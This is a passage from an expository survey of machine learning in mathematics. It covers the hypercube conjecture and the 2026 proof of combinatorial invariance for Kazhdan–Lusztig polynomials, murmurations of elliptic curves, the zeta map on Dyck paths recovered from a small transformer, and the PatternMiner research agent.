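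They turned this observation into a definition that doesn't mention labels. A set J of vertices is a hypercube decomposition of the interval if it meets two conditions:

1. J consists of everything in the interval at or below some vertex z other than y. If J contains two adjoining edges of a diamond (a bottom vertex, two middle ones and a top), it contains the whole diamond.
2. At every vertex of J, consider the edges that lead up out of J. Whenever no upward path joins the upper ends of some of these edges to one another, those edges span exactly one hypercube in the graph.

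The formula computes a quantity from which one can recover the polynomial. With ℓ for the length of the interval, it is

∂P(q) = (P(q) − q^ℓ·P(1/q)) / (1 − q) = inductive piece + hypercube piece

The inductive piece uses the part of the graph inside J, and the hypercube piece uses the part outside it. For the 4-crown the calculation is short:

- J contains the permutations that start with 0, which are 0213, 0231, 0312 and 0321.
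- Two edges lead out of J from the bottom vertex, to 2013 and 1203. They span a square whose far corner is 2103.
- For the hypercube piece, each non-empty set of k such edges contributes (q − 1)^(k−1) times the polynomial from the far corner of its hypercube up to y. Those polynomials are all 1 here, so the total is 1 + 1 + (q − 1) = 1 + q. Replacing q by 1/q and multiplying by q^(ℓ−1) = q² gives q + q².
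- For the inductive piece, J is itself an interval of length 2 with polynomial 1. It contributes (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q.
- The two pieces add up to 1 + 2q + q². Multiplying by 1 − q gives 1 + q − q² − q³, which must equal P(q) − q³·P(1/q). Since the degree of P is at most (ℓ − 1)/2 = 1, P is the lower half, 1 + q.

In general, computing the pieces requires the polynomials of smaller intervals, but only of intervals inside [x, y]. The usual method has to use information from outside [x, y], which is one reason we can learn so little about invariance from it.

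### What they proved and what they conjectured

Blundell and colleagues proved that the set with 0 in its original position is always a hypercube decomposition and that the formula is correct for it. Davies and colleagues call this decomposition canonical. The proof uses the geometry of Schubert varieties, not the network, and doesn't explain how the network made its predictions. The match between the salient edges and the edges in the formula is suggestive, but those edges could be salient even if the network computes nothing like the two pieces.

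The theorem does not prove combinatorial invariance, because finding the canonical decomposition requires knowing where the 0 is, and the unlabelled graph doesn't show that.

The researchers then tried the formula on other hypercube decompositions. The 4-crown has four, one below each permutation of length 3. The set below 0321 keeps 0 in first place, and the set below 2103 keeps 3 in last place. The sets below 2031 and 1302 do neither. The formula still gives 1 + q for all four, because a symmetry of the crown takes any one of them to any other.

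Larger intervals lack this symmetry, so there is no easy reason for different decompositions to agree, but they did in every test. Davies and colleagues checked all the roughly three million intervals in the groups up to S₇ and more than 130,000 from S₈ and S₉. By the time of the 2022 paper, Blundell and colleagues had checked over a million from S₈ and S₉. They conjectured that the formula is correct for every hypercube decomposition of every interval in a symmetric group.

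This would imply combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. Given an unlabelled graph, one could search for any set that meets the two conditions, and the theorem guarantees that at least one exists. One could then compute the polynomials of the smaller intervals in the same way and put them into the formula, without using any labels.

Invariance does not, in turn, imply that the formula is correct for every decomposition. If invariance is true, the formula is correct for any decomposition that would be the canonical one under some other labelling of the same graph, because everything in the formula depends only on the graph. But a graph may have decompositions that are not canonical under any labelling, and the formula could still be wrong for those.

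Blundell and colleagues also gave other mathematicians a specific starting point for a proof. The conjecture would follow if a certain restriction map between cohomology groups were surjective, meaning that its outputs covered the whole target.

### Partial proofs

Mathematicians already knew that invariance holds for lower intervals, those whose bottom vertex is the identity. Francesco Brenti had proved this for symmetric groups using special matchings, which pair up the vertices of an interval. Grant Barkley and Gaetz, who began working on the conjecture together in 2022, found a new proof that used hypercube decompositions instead. They then used hypercubes to prove invariance for elementary intervals, a larger class that includes the lower ones.

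The formula was harder to prove, even for intervals where invariance had long been known. In *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved that every hypercube decomposition of a lower interval gives the right polynomial. (BBDVW are the initials of the five people who proposed the formula.) This was the first proof of the formula for a non-trivial class of intervals.

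The next big advance came in January, when Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026) proved in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* that the graph determines the coefficient of q in every Coxeter group. They deduced the full conjecture for intervals of length up to 6.

Counting paths shows why one coefficient is enough up to that length. Each edge is labelled with its swap, and the swaps are put in a suitable fixed order. An upward path is increasing if its labels rise at every step. The polynomial is determined by how many increasing paths there are of each number of steps, both in the interval and in the smaller intervals inside it. Every swap changes the length by an odd number, so an interval of length 6 has only paths of six, four and two steps. Exactly one of the six-step paths is increasing. The two-step paths come in pairs, one increasing and one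 decreasing, so half of them are increasing, and they can be counted without labels. Only the number of increasing four-step paths is missing, and the coefficient of q determines it. At length 7 two numbers are missing, for paths of five and three steps, and one coefficient is no longer enough.

By the Sydney institute's account, this result extended ideas of Dyer and Leonardo Patimo, after discussions about another family of geometric spaces during a research semester in 2025. Hypercubes were not the main source, but the 2021 work contributed indirectly. The same account describes the excitement it generated, and Geordie Williamson, who helped develop the formula, also helped organize the semester. For longer intervals, *PatternMiner* (2026), a system described in a later section, produced a further conjecture that would imply invariance at length 13.

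### The proof of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results by an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One manuscript, *Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, dated 24 September, proved the conjecture of Lusztig and Dyer. According to Libedinsky's *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (2026), it proves the conjecture "in full generality", not just for symmetric groups. About 45 per cent of the papers in the collection came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but the specialists who cited this proof in the following weeks referred only to the manuscript.

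A proof of that scope has to go beyond the 2021 formula. Blundell and colleagues had pointed out that H₃ contains an interval whose graph is the 5-crown, which is like the 4-crown but with a ring of ten vertices. This interval has no hypercube decomposition. To see this, let J be everything below one of the upper ring vertices. J then contains two of the five lower ring vertices and leaves out three. The edges from the bottom to those three would have to span a cube, so any two of those edges would have to span a square. The edges to the outer two vertices don't, because those vertices have no common neighbour above them. A smaller J leaves out even more vertices and fails for the same reason. The formula therefore does not apply to this interval, and a proof needs another argument to cover it.

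The proof of invariance does not establish the formula either, since invariance could hold even if the formula failed for some decomposition. Mathematicians have wanted to define these polynomials directly from the interval, and also to classify the intervals themselves. Libedinsky describes both problems as "wide open" in the same passage that reports the proof of invariance. A proof of the 2021 formula for all decompositions would have solved the first problem for symmetric groups, so the formula is probably still a conjecture outside the cases that Barkley and Gaetz settled.

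We could know that the graph determines the polynomial without knowing how. Given invariance, a crude way to find the polynomial of an unlabelled graph from a symmetric group is to list labelled intervals in S₂, S₃, S₄ and so on until one matches, then run the usual calculation on it. Any match would give the same polynomial. But this method puts the labels back, so it doesn't explain how the graph alone determines the polynomial, and it would be hopelessly slow for large graphs.

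| Statement | Uses labels? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is correct for the canonical decomposition (symmetric groups) | Yes | Proved by Blundell and colleagues |
| The formula is correct for every hypercube decomposition (symmetric groups) | No | Proved for lower intervals by Barkley and Gaetz; apparently open otherwise |
| The graph determines the polynomial (all Coxeter groups) | No | Proved by OpenAI's model |

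Work on computing the polynomials has continued. Caselli and Marietti had nearly finished *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026) when the OpenAI collection appeared. Their main motivation was invariance, but they had been working towards an algorithm that would compute the polynomial from the graph. Their algorithm works for a family of intervals that includes all those whose bottom vertex has length 0 or 1. They argue that the approach is of interest regardless of the conjecture's status. That seems right, because a way to compute the polynomial from the graph is still useful after someone has proved that the graph determines it.

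Others are working on statements stronger than invariance. In *Flip combinatorial invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) study how the increasing paths divide into groups. Each pair of consecutive steps in a path has one partner, another two-step route between the same endpoints. Replacing a pair with its partner is called a flip, and a flipclass is a set of paths connected by flips. The flip conjecture is that the unlabelled structure of a flipclass determines how many of its paths are increasing. It applies to Weyl groups, a class of Coxeter groups that includes the symmetric groups, and it implies ordinary invariance for them. The same statement is false for H₃, a Coxeter group outside this class, even though ordinary invariance holds there. Esposito and colleagues settled the case in which a flipclass has exactly one increasing path. They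 note that the general flip conjecture remained open after OpenAI's proof.

### What the tested formula was worth

The tests of the hypercube formula were stricter than those of the first knot conjecture because the formula has no adjustable constants. It gives one polynomial for each decomposition, so a single wrong coefficient anywhere in S₇ would have disproved it. The tests covered every interval and every decomposition up to S₇, so within that range the sample could not have been unrepresentative.

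Even so, all the tests stopped at S₉, and an earlier conjecture about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials had held that far before failing in S₁₀. Mathematicians had conjectured that in symmetric groups the coefficient of the highest degree allowed, (ℓ − 1)/2, is always 0 or 1. This is true in every group up to S₉, but McLarnan and Warrington found a counterexample in S₁₀ in 2003. A mathematician in 2022 could therefore reasonably have believed the hypercube formula and still refused to rely on it in further work.

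People used the formula mainly to decide what to work on. The theorem about the canonical decomposition, the new proof for lower intervals and the result for elementary intervals are all unconditional, so they would hold even if the formula were false for some decomposition in S₁₀. Belief in the formula led specialists to study hypercubes, and that work produced proved results. It did not produce a full proof of invariance in five years, although by January 2026 specialists had proved invariance up to length 6 in all Coxeter groups.

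Libedinsky also modelled a theorem about a related family of polynomials on the old invariance conjecture, replacing the unlabelled graph with the shape of a polytope, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions. If two of these polytopes have the same shape and size, their polynomials are equal. For example, the symmetry types D₅ and E₆ can produce the same five-dimensional polytope with 68 vertices. Lusztig's formula for the polynomial adds up terms over a group of 1,920 elements in the first case and 51,840 in the second, and the results agree. For these polynomials, there are now the two things Libedinsky wanted, a direct construction from the polytope and a full classification of when two polytopes match.

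In 2021 a network supplied the clue, and people found the statement and proved it. For the polytope theorem, the roles were almost reversed. Libedinsky formulated the statement and had the language model Claude Fable 5 test it on 212,441 polytopes. Given little more than the statement, the model then produced a three-page proof. Libedinsky corrected errors, filled in details and expanded the proof into a paper of more than twenty pages.

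## Elliptic curves: the oscillations called murmurations

In 2022 four researchers using machine learning to sort elliptic curves found a wave in some simple averages. Mathematicians have since proved that similar waves occur in several related families, but as of November 2026 nobody had proved that the wave occurs in the original setting. With knots and permutations, by contrast, mathematicians proved theorems about the same kinds of objects they had used to train the networks.

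### Counting points modulo a prime

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of a cubic equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Number theorists mostly want the solutions in which x and y are fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third, so known solutions lead to new ones. The rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinitely many others in this way. The curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has rank 0, and its only fractional solutions are (0, 0) and (0, −1). The curve y² + y = x³ − x has rank 1 and infinitely many solutions, including (2, 2), (6, 14) and (1/4, −5/8). According to *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026), no proven method computes the rank of every curve.

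It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime p, where only remainders after division by p matter. For p = 5, the expression y² + y takes the values 0, 2, 1, 2, 0 as y runs from 0 to 4. This gives the solutions of y² + y = x³ − x:

| x | x³ − x modulo 5 | Matching y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | none |
| 4 | 0 | 0, 4 |

There are seven solutions, and mathematicians by convention add a "point at infinity", for a total of eight points. The Frobenius trace a_p is p + 1 minus the number of points, so here a₅ = 6 − 8 = −2. The rank-0 curve has two solutions modulo 5, and therefore three points, so its a₅ is 6 − 3 = 3. A low trace means many points, and a_p always lies between −2√p and 2√p.

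After early computer calculations, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured a relation between the traces and the rank. Curves of higher rank tend to have more points modulo p, and therefore lower traces. Over the primes below 100, the traces add up to −14 for the rank-1 curve above and to 31 for the rank-0 curve.

The conductor N of a curve measures its complexity. The prime factors of N are the primes modulo which the curve has a singular point, such as a cusp or a crossing. For y² + y = x³ − x this happens only at 37, where the singular point is (5, 18), and the conductor is 37. Curves with the same trace at every prime form an isogeny class, which researchers usually count once.

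### How the pattern turned up

In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that simple classifiers could predict the rank of a curve from a list of its traces. One of their methods was logistic regression, which multiplies each trace by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later test that used 1,000 traces per curve and separated rank 0 from rank 1 with 96.1 per cent accuracy.

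Experts objected that the classifier might be detecting something simpler than the rank. Number theorists combine the traces into a function L(E, s) = Σ aₙ/nˢ, in which aₙ is a trace when n is prime and the traces determine the other coefficients. This L-function has a symmetry that relates its values at s and 2 − s, up to a sign ε called the root number. The root number is +1 for rank 0 and −1 for rank 1, so the classifier could tell these ranks apart by finding the sign alone. But curves of rank 2 are also expected to have root number +1, so the sign should not distinguish them from curves of rank 0, and logistic regression still separated the two with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

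According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight*, Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the classifiers worked so well. Pozdnyakov took the curves with conductors from 7,500 to 10,000 and averaged their traces separately for each rank:

f_r(n) = (1/|𝓔_r|) · Σ a_{pₙ}(E)

Here pₙ is the n-th prime, and the sum runs over the set 𝓔_r of isogeny classes of rank r in that range. There were 4,328 classes of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1. The two averages formed waves that were roughly mirror images. Oliver thought they looked like a flock of starlings, and the group named them murmurations.

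Principal component analysis gave a similar result. This method finds, without using the ranks, the weighted sum of the traces that varies most from curve to curve. On 8,600 curves from the same range of conductors, this sum largely separated rank 0 from rank 1, and its weights followed a smooth, decaying oscillation.

The wave is visible even in a small table. These are averages for conductors from 200 to 400, taken over 256 classes of even rank and 190 of odd rank:

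| p | Even rank | Odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 29 | 0.039 | −0.974 |
| 31 | −0.266 | −1.047 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 79 | −0.742 | −0.542 |
| 83 | 0.031 | −0.189 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

At the prime 13, the odd-rank curves have the lower traces, as expected. At 53 they have the higher traces, which the old rule about rank does not predict.

This pattern was easy for experts to miss. For a prime p near 4,000, the traces of different curves typically scatter by about √p ≈ 63. Averaging over 4,328 curves reduces the scatter to about 1, which makes a wave 3 or 4 high visible. But number theorists usually divide each trace by 2√p, which puts it between −1 and 1. On that scale the wave is only about 0.03 high near p = 4,000, and it shrinks further as p grows. Pozdnyakov had not normalised the traces, and Oliver doubts that the group would have found the pattern if he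 had.

They were also lucky that their database sorts curves by conductor, because most other orderings would have hidden the wave. Similar equations can have very different conductors. For example, y² = x³ − 11x + 6 has conductor 17, while y² = x³ + 11x + 6 has conductor 100,736.

Machine learning was useful here mainly because researchers needed to explain why it succeeded. The plotted quantity is an ordinary average, and He and colleagues report that experts think Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the pattern in their own data in the 1950s.

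### The same wave at every scale

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, one of the database's managing editors, eventually computed a new data set of more than a billion curves to see whether the pattern held at larger conductors. The wave had the same shape whether the averages covered 15,000 curves or a million. When the conductors doubled, the primes at which the wave crossed zero roughly doubled too, so the average seemed to depend on p/N, the ratio of the prime to the conductor.

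Wachs (2026), in *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, measured the rank-0 wave for 168,760 isogeny classes with conductors below 100,000. The average trace starts out positive and changes sign when p/N is about 0.111, 0.292 and 0.660. Its maximum is 3.44, near p/N = 0.44, and its minimum is −3.85, near p/N = 0.86. The waves for conductors from 10,000 to 50,000 and from 50,000 to 100,000 have a correlation of 0.998. Even the small table fits these ratios reasonably well. At a conductor of 300, the first two sign changes should come near p = 33 and p = 88, and in the table they come at about 30 and 81.

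Individual curves do not follow the wave, and even groups of rank-0 curves differ. The first sign change comes near p/N = 0.16 in the quarter of the curves with the smallest values of L(E, 1), and near 0.04 in the quarter with the largest.

In an earlier version, Wachs also claimed that the order of the Tate–Shafarevich group, another invariant of a curve, carried information about the traces beyond that in the other standard invariants, but withdrew the claim in October 2026. The order in the tables is computed from the other invariants, so it cannot add to the information they contain together, and more data would not have exposed this mistake.

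### Zubrilina's theorem

The first proof concerned modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable, each with a list of coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. A newform is a basic modular form with a whole number N, called its level, that is analogous to the conductor of an elliptic curve. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a newform of weight 2 with the same traces and a level equal to the curve's conductor. But most newforms do not come from elliptic curves, because their coefficients are not all rational.

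According to Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov, Jordan Ellenberg suggested that Sutherland also look at these other newforms. Peter Sarnak then proposed a precise notion of murmuration density, a function that the averages should approach. Mathematicians usually multiply each coefficient a_p by the root number ε before averaging, which combines the two mirror-image waves into one. In *On Murmurations and Trace Formulas* (2025), David Lowry-Duda accordingly describes murmurations as correlations between coefficients and root numbers.

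Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, proved a formula for the density of newforms of any fixed even weight whose level is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. The average is over levels in a short interval starting at X, for a prime P of comparable size, and y = P/X. For weight 2, with rounded constants, it approaches

M(y) ≈ 7.86√y − 17.03y + 3.97·Σ ν(r)√(4y − r²)

The sum runs over whole numbers r from 1 to 2√y. The factor ν(r) depends on the primes that divide r, and ν(1) = 1.

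The proof starts with two operators on the space of newforms of level N. One multiplies each newform by its coefficient a_P, and the other multiplies it by its root number, up to a fixed sign. The sum of ε·a_P over all the newforms is therefore the trace of a combined operator. A trace formula gives the same number in a different way, which for weight 2 is

Σ ε·a_P = ½H(4PN) + Σ H(4PN − r²N²) − (P + 1)

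Here H(D) is a class number, which counts the essentially different expressions ax² + bxy + cy² with b² − 4ac = −D, with special weights for a few symmetric ones. Level 11 has a single newform, and its root number is +1. For P = 2 the formula has no terms with r and gives ½·2 − 3 = −2, which is a₂. For P = 3 the term r = 1 appears because 3/11 is just over ¼, and the formula gives ½·4 + 1 − 4 = −1, which is a₃.

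A single class number is hard to predict, but on average H(D) grows in proportion to √D. Since √(4PN − r²N²) = N√(4y − r²), averaging over levels turns the class numbers into the square roots in M(y). The average oscillates because the term −17.03y lowers it, while a new square root raises it sharply each time y passes ¼, 1, 9/4 and so on. Zubrilina proved that the density changes sign infinitely often.

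The restriction to square-free levels keeps the trace formula simple. According to *Variations on murmurations* (2025), the same phenomenon appears numerically at other levels, but nobody had yet proved it there.

### Proofs for other families

Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, list several further families with proved densities:

- Dirichlet characters, which are periodic sequences used to study primes, by Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov.
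- Modular forms of level 1 as the weight grows, by Jonathan Bober, Andrew Booker, Min Lee and Lowry-Duda.
- Maass forms of level 1, which are non-holomorphic relatives of modular forms, by Booker, Lee, Lowry-Duda, Andrei Seymour-Howell and Zubrilina.
- Hecke L-functions of imaginary quadratic fields, by Zeyu Wang.

Most of these proofs use trace formulas, which work for complete families of such forms. No comparable formula picks out only the forms that come from elliptic curves.

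### What is proved for elliptic curves

Sawin and Sutherland made progress by instead ordering the curves by naive height, which is the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B² for a curve written as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Averaging ε·a_p at a fixed prime shows no wave in this order. The wave returns when, following a suggestion by Bober, they first average over a range of p/N for each curve separately and then average over the curves.

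Their proof uses the Voronoi summation formula, which holds for every elliptic curve:

(ε/N)·Σ aₙW(n/N) = Σ (aₙ/√n)·∫ W(u)·2π√u·J₁(4π√(un)) du

W is a smooth weight that selects a range of n/N, and J₁ is a Bessel function, which oscillates somewhat like a sine wave. The left side sums many coefficients with n comparable to N. On the right, the first few terms dominate and the root number no longer appears. Since a₁ = 1 for every curve, all curves share the wave 2π√u·J₁(4π√u). The other coefficients vary from curve to curve and mostly average out.

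Sawin and Sutherland proved that the average over curves of bounded height converges when it includes all whole numbers n, and gave the limit explicitly. They also proved a version for numbers without small prime factors, which led them to a conjecture for primes alone. They think the conjecture would be very difficult to prove. They tested it on curves of height up to 2²⁸ and found good agreement, apart from a slight downward bias that shrank as the height increased. Kumar (2026), in *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, showed that the version for all n still holds in much narrower ranges of n/N, with widths down to roughly X^(−3/10) for curves of height up to X.

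Alex Cowan had already derived a form of murmurations for curves ordered by height in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024). That result is for primes but assumes the ratios conjectures about averages of L-functions, the generalised Riemann hypothesis and several other statements. Sawin and Sutherland note that it is unclear how to compute Cowan's density, so nobody could yet compare it with data.

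| Family | Average | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newforms of fixed weight and square-free level | ε·a_p | Proved by Zubrilina |
| Elliptic curves by height | ε·aₙ over all n near N | Proved by Sawin and Sutherland |
| Elliptic curves by height | ε·a_p over primes only | Explicit conjecture; a related formula by Cowan is conditional |
| Elliptic curves by conductor, split by rank | a_p | Empirical |

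The last row shows the original observation. Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects of proving even a partial result for curves ordered by conductor "grim", because almost no statistical results exist for curves in that order. According to Wachs, they do give a prediction for curves of prime conductor.

Zubrilina's theorem gives limited support to that last row. Between conductors 7,500 and 10,000 there are about four isogeny classes of elliptic curves for each whole number, while a prime level of that size has about 730 newforms. The average over all the newforms could therefore approach M(y) regardless of the average over elliptic curves. The curves' wave differs from M(y), which changes sign near 0.21, 0.25 and 0.70 and rises only to about 1.2 between the last two, compared with 3.44 for the curves. Zubrilina also points out that the shapes do not match and that the theorem does not explain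 the elliptic-curve data.

The theorem of Sawin and Sutherland is better evidence. The wave 2π√u·J₁(4π√u) changes sign at about 0.09, 0.31 and 0.66, close to the 0.111, 0.292 and 0.660 that Wachs measured in conductor order. The summation formula also holds for each curve separately, so it does not depend on their order. It explains why coefficients near the conductor should be correlated with the root number. To prove the original pattern, mathematicians would still need to control the averages in conductor order and restrict the sum to primes. The wave is unlikely to disappear at larger conductors, but its exact limiting shape is much less certain.

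### What rank-predicting networks use

None of these proofs shows that a network uses murmurations to predict rank. There is an older alternative, the Mestre–Nagao sum:

(1/log b)·Σ (log p/p)·a_p

The sum runs over primes p up to a bound b. Its weights shrink steadily as p increases and never change sign, unlike a murmuration. Mathematicians have long used such sums to search for curves of high rank.

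Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for Elliptic Curves*. They trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the list of traces, on four ranges of conductors. They measured the saliency of each trace for each rank with the kind of attribution that Davies and colleagues had used on knots.

Early in training, the saliency curves for ranks 0 and 1 looked like murmurations. Bieri and colleagues explain that when a network starts with small random weights, the first steps of training move the weights in the direction of the difference between the class averages. For ranks 0 and 1, that difference is the murmuration. A simple classifier should therefore show the pattern early in training, whatever method it uses later.

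For conductors up to 10,000, the oscillation faded during training and the network came to rely more on small primes, much like the Mestre–Nagao weights. For conductors from 300,000 to 310,000, there was no visible murmuration when the network received primes up to 10,000, but with primes up to 310,000 the oscillation for rank 1 remained throughout training. He and colleagues had written in March 2026 that Mestre–Nagao sums ultimately dominate such signals, a claim that now looks too general.

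The networks that received more primes were slightly less accurate:

| Conductors | Accuracy, primes up to 10,000 | Accuracy, primes up to the largest conductor |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10,000 | 99.81% | same |
| 100,000–110,000 | 99.27% | 98.54% |
| 200,000–210,000 | 98.74% | 97.53% |
| 300,000–310,000 | 98.34% | 96.63% |

At large conductors, the networks that showed the murmuration most clearly were not the best at predicting rank. A network can therefore predict rank without most of this pattern, even though the pattern is real.

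The later saliency curves are also harder to interpret. In the first three epochs (short rounds of training), a simple weighted sum of the traces closely reproduced the network's scores and always chose the same rank. Later, the approximation's typical error was 0.3 to 1.0 times the change in score it was meant to explain. A late curve that resembles the Mestre–Nagao weights is therefore evidence about which primes matter, but it doesn't show that the network computes a sum with those weights.

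## PatternMiner and the zeta map: theorems read from small trained models

In the earlier cases, researchers learned from a network mainly by scoring its inputs, which can show what the network relies on but not what it does with that information. Two 2026 projects also looked inside small networks. In one, three mathematicians used a network's internals to find an algorithm, and proved that it computes a known function, the zeta map. In the other, a system called PatternMiner, which had a language model train and interpret small models, proved several new theorems, though most of them did not come from the models' internals.

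### Dyck paths and the zeta map

A Dyck path is a walk of n up-steps and n down-steps that starts and ends on the ground and never goes below it. Writing 1 for up and 0 for down turns the path into a word, such as 11010010 for n = 4. There are 14 such paths for n = 4 and 742,900 for n = 13.

Listing the level from which each up-step starts gives the path's area sequence, here (0, 1, 1, 0). Mathematicians attach three numbers to a path:

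- The area is the sum of the area sequence, here 2.
- The dinv is the number of pairs in the sequence whose earlier entry equals the later one or exceeds it by 1, here 4.
- For the bounce, imagine a ball that rises until it meets the start of a down-step of the path, falls to the ground, and repeats this until the end. Each time it lands before the end, add the number of up-steps it still has to make.

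The zeta map, which James Haglund described in 2003, pairs up Dyck paths so that the dinv and area of a path become the area and bounce of its image. It explains why two formulas for the same polynomial agree:

Σ q^dinv · t^area = Σ q^area · t^bounce

The usual recipe scans the area sequence from left to right for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, writing 0 for each entry equal to k − 1 and 1 for each entry equal to k. For (0, 1, 1, 0) the scans give 11, 0110 and 00, so the image is 11011000. Its area is 4, and its bounce is 2 because the ball lands once before the end, with two up-steps left.

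Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose this map as a test case because a computer can produce unlimited correct examples. They used SageMath, a mathematics program whose version of the map works on a reversed path, as *A description of the Zeta map on Dyck paths area sequences* (2022) points out. That version outputs the zeta map's image read backward with 0 and 1 exchanged, which here is 11100100.

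### What the network supplied and what people added

The network was a very small transformer with 339,716 parameters. Its encoder reads the path, and its decoder writes the image one digit at a time. Before writing each digit, the decoder assigns attention weights, which set how much each input position contributes. The network learned the map for n = 13 almost perfectly.

For the first digit, the attention weights were concentrated on the highest positions in the path. They then tended to shift rightward along runs of down-steps, dropping one level at a time. Up-steps received no attention. In an earlier version of the study, *From Black Box to Bijection*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2025) blocked all attention to up-steps, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 per cent. They also trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from a network's activations. It recovered the level of each position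 with 84 per cent accuracy.

From these clues they wrote an explicit procedure, the scaffolding map. It begins at the highest peaks, where an up-step meets a down-step, and writes down their digits from right to left. Each peak then sends one marker right along the down-steps that follow it and another left along the up-steps before it. The procedure drops one level, adds any peaks at that level, and writes the digits at all the current positions, again from right to left. For 11010010 it runs as follows:

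| Level | Positions visited | Digits written |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 11 |
| 1 | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 1001 |
| 0 | 8, 6 | 00 |

The result is correctly 11100100. Half of the visited positions are up-steps, and the network paid no attention to up-steps, so people must have supplied that half of the procedure. The rightward movement along down-steps is much closer to what they saw in the weights.

The proof compares the two recipes level by level. At each level, the markers and peaks together cover exactly the steps that end there. The proof replaces each up-step with the level where it starts and each down-step with the level where it ends. Positions 7, 5, 3 and 1 become 0, 1, 1, 0, which is the area sequence read from right to left. In general, level k gives the entries of the area sequence equal to k − 1 or k, read from right to left, which are the entries the reversed recipe uses. The theorem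 holds for every n, although the network was trained only on n = 13.

The same argument shows that the new algorithm is similar to older ones. Sorting the steps by the level where they end, highest first, and reading each level from right to left gives the same output. Mathematicians already had "sweep" algorithms of this kind, and Huang and colleagues say that theirs differs mainly in its use of peaks. They found a new way to compute a known function, which is a smaller result than the knot theorem.

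As in the earlier cases, the theorem does not show that the network uses the scaffolding map. Huang and colleagues describe the network's version as "fuzzy", citing the imperfect probe, and report that networks trained from other random starting points may reach different internal solutions.

### How PatternMiner works

Interpreting one network in this way takes people a lot of work. The system in *PatternMiner*, which Michael Zeng, Junaid Hasan and colleagues built, gives most of that work to a language-model agent. The user supplies a broad objective, such as finding out when certain constants are zero, along with a budget and some literature. The agent then repeats a cycle:

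1. It chooses a prediction task that a small model could learn and computes examples with mathematical software.
2. It trains the model, which may be anything from a linear formula to a transformer, and compares it with a naive baseline on several kinds of test data.
3. It interprets the model. For decision trees it looks at thresholds and at which quantities matter most. For networks it uses probes and activation patching, which copies internal activations from one input to another to see how the prediction changes.
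4. It states a conjecture and compares it with known results.
5. It searches for counterexamples, and uses any that it finds to revise the conjecture or to train the next model.

The agent may attempt a proof at any point, and every proof then gets an adversarial review.

The developers tried the system on five problems from Richard Stanley's 2000 survey of positivity problems. These concern numbers from algebra that are, or may be, nonnegative, and nobody fully understands why. Each problem took between 17 and 62 research sessions.

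| Stanley's problem | New theorems | Known results recovered | Refuted or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: Kronecker coefficients | None | Inequalities on the largest parts; bounds for hook shapes | Two-row inequalities: false |
| 11: Schubert structure constants | A limit on projection tests; an inequality that settles two recent conjectures | Two conditions that force a constant to be zero | — |
| 12: Character-table row sums | A formula and a fast algorithm for some families | A formula for hook shapes | A learned cancellation rule: false |
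| 16: Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | Restrictions on any failure of combinatorial invariance at length 13 | Invariance up to length 12 | Two bounds on coefficients: open |
| 18: Monomial immanants | Nonnegative coefficients for shapes whose rows after the first have length at most 2 | None | A stronger shortcut: false |

OpenAI's general proof of combinatorial invariance has since overtaken the restrictions at length 13.

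The patterns that came most directly from trained models were mostly known or false. Work on Kronecker coefficients produced both kinds. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of whole numbers, largest first. Each partition labels a basic representation of the symmetric group, and a Kronecker coefficient counts how often one of these representations occurs in the product of two others. Decision trees trained to predict which coefficients are zero relied mainly on the largest parts. This led the agent to a known condition: if a coefficient is positive, subtracting the largest part of each of the three partitions from n gives three numbers that satisfy the triangle inequalities, meaning none exceeds the sum of the other two.

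The agent then looked at the zero coefficients that this condition misses and guessed that the same inequality should hold after subtracting the two largest parts of each partition from n. This is false for n = 3. The partitions (1, 1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 1) leave 1, 0 and 0, and 1 is greater than 0 + 0, yet their coefficient is 1. Of the 4,014 cases the proposed condition excluded, 1,344 had positive coefficients.

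The learned rule for row sums failed in a more familiar way, in that it did not generalize from its training data. It was supposed to match each negative term in a sum with a different positive term, which would show that the total is nonnegative. The rule made no double assignments in training but made five among the 17 held-out terms. Random rules made a median of four.

Most of the new theorems came from computed examples and algebra. The limit on projection tests has the closest connection with model training.

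### Zeros that need every dimension

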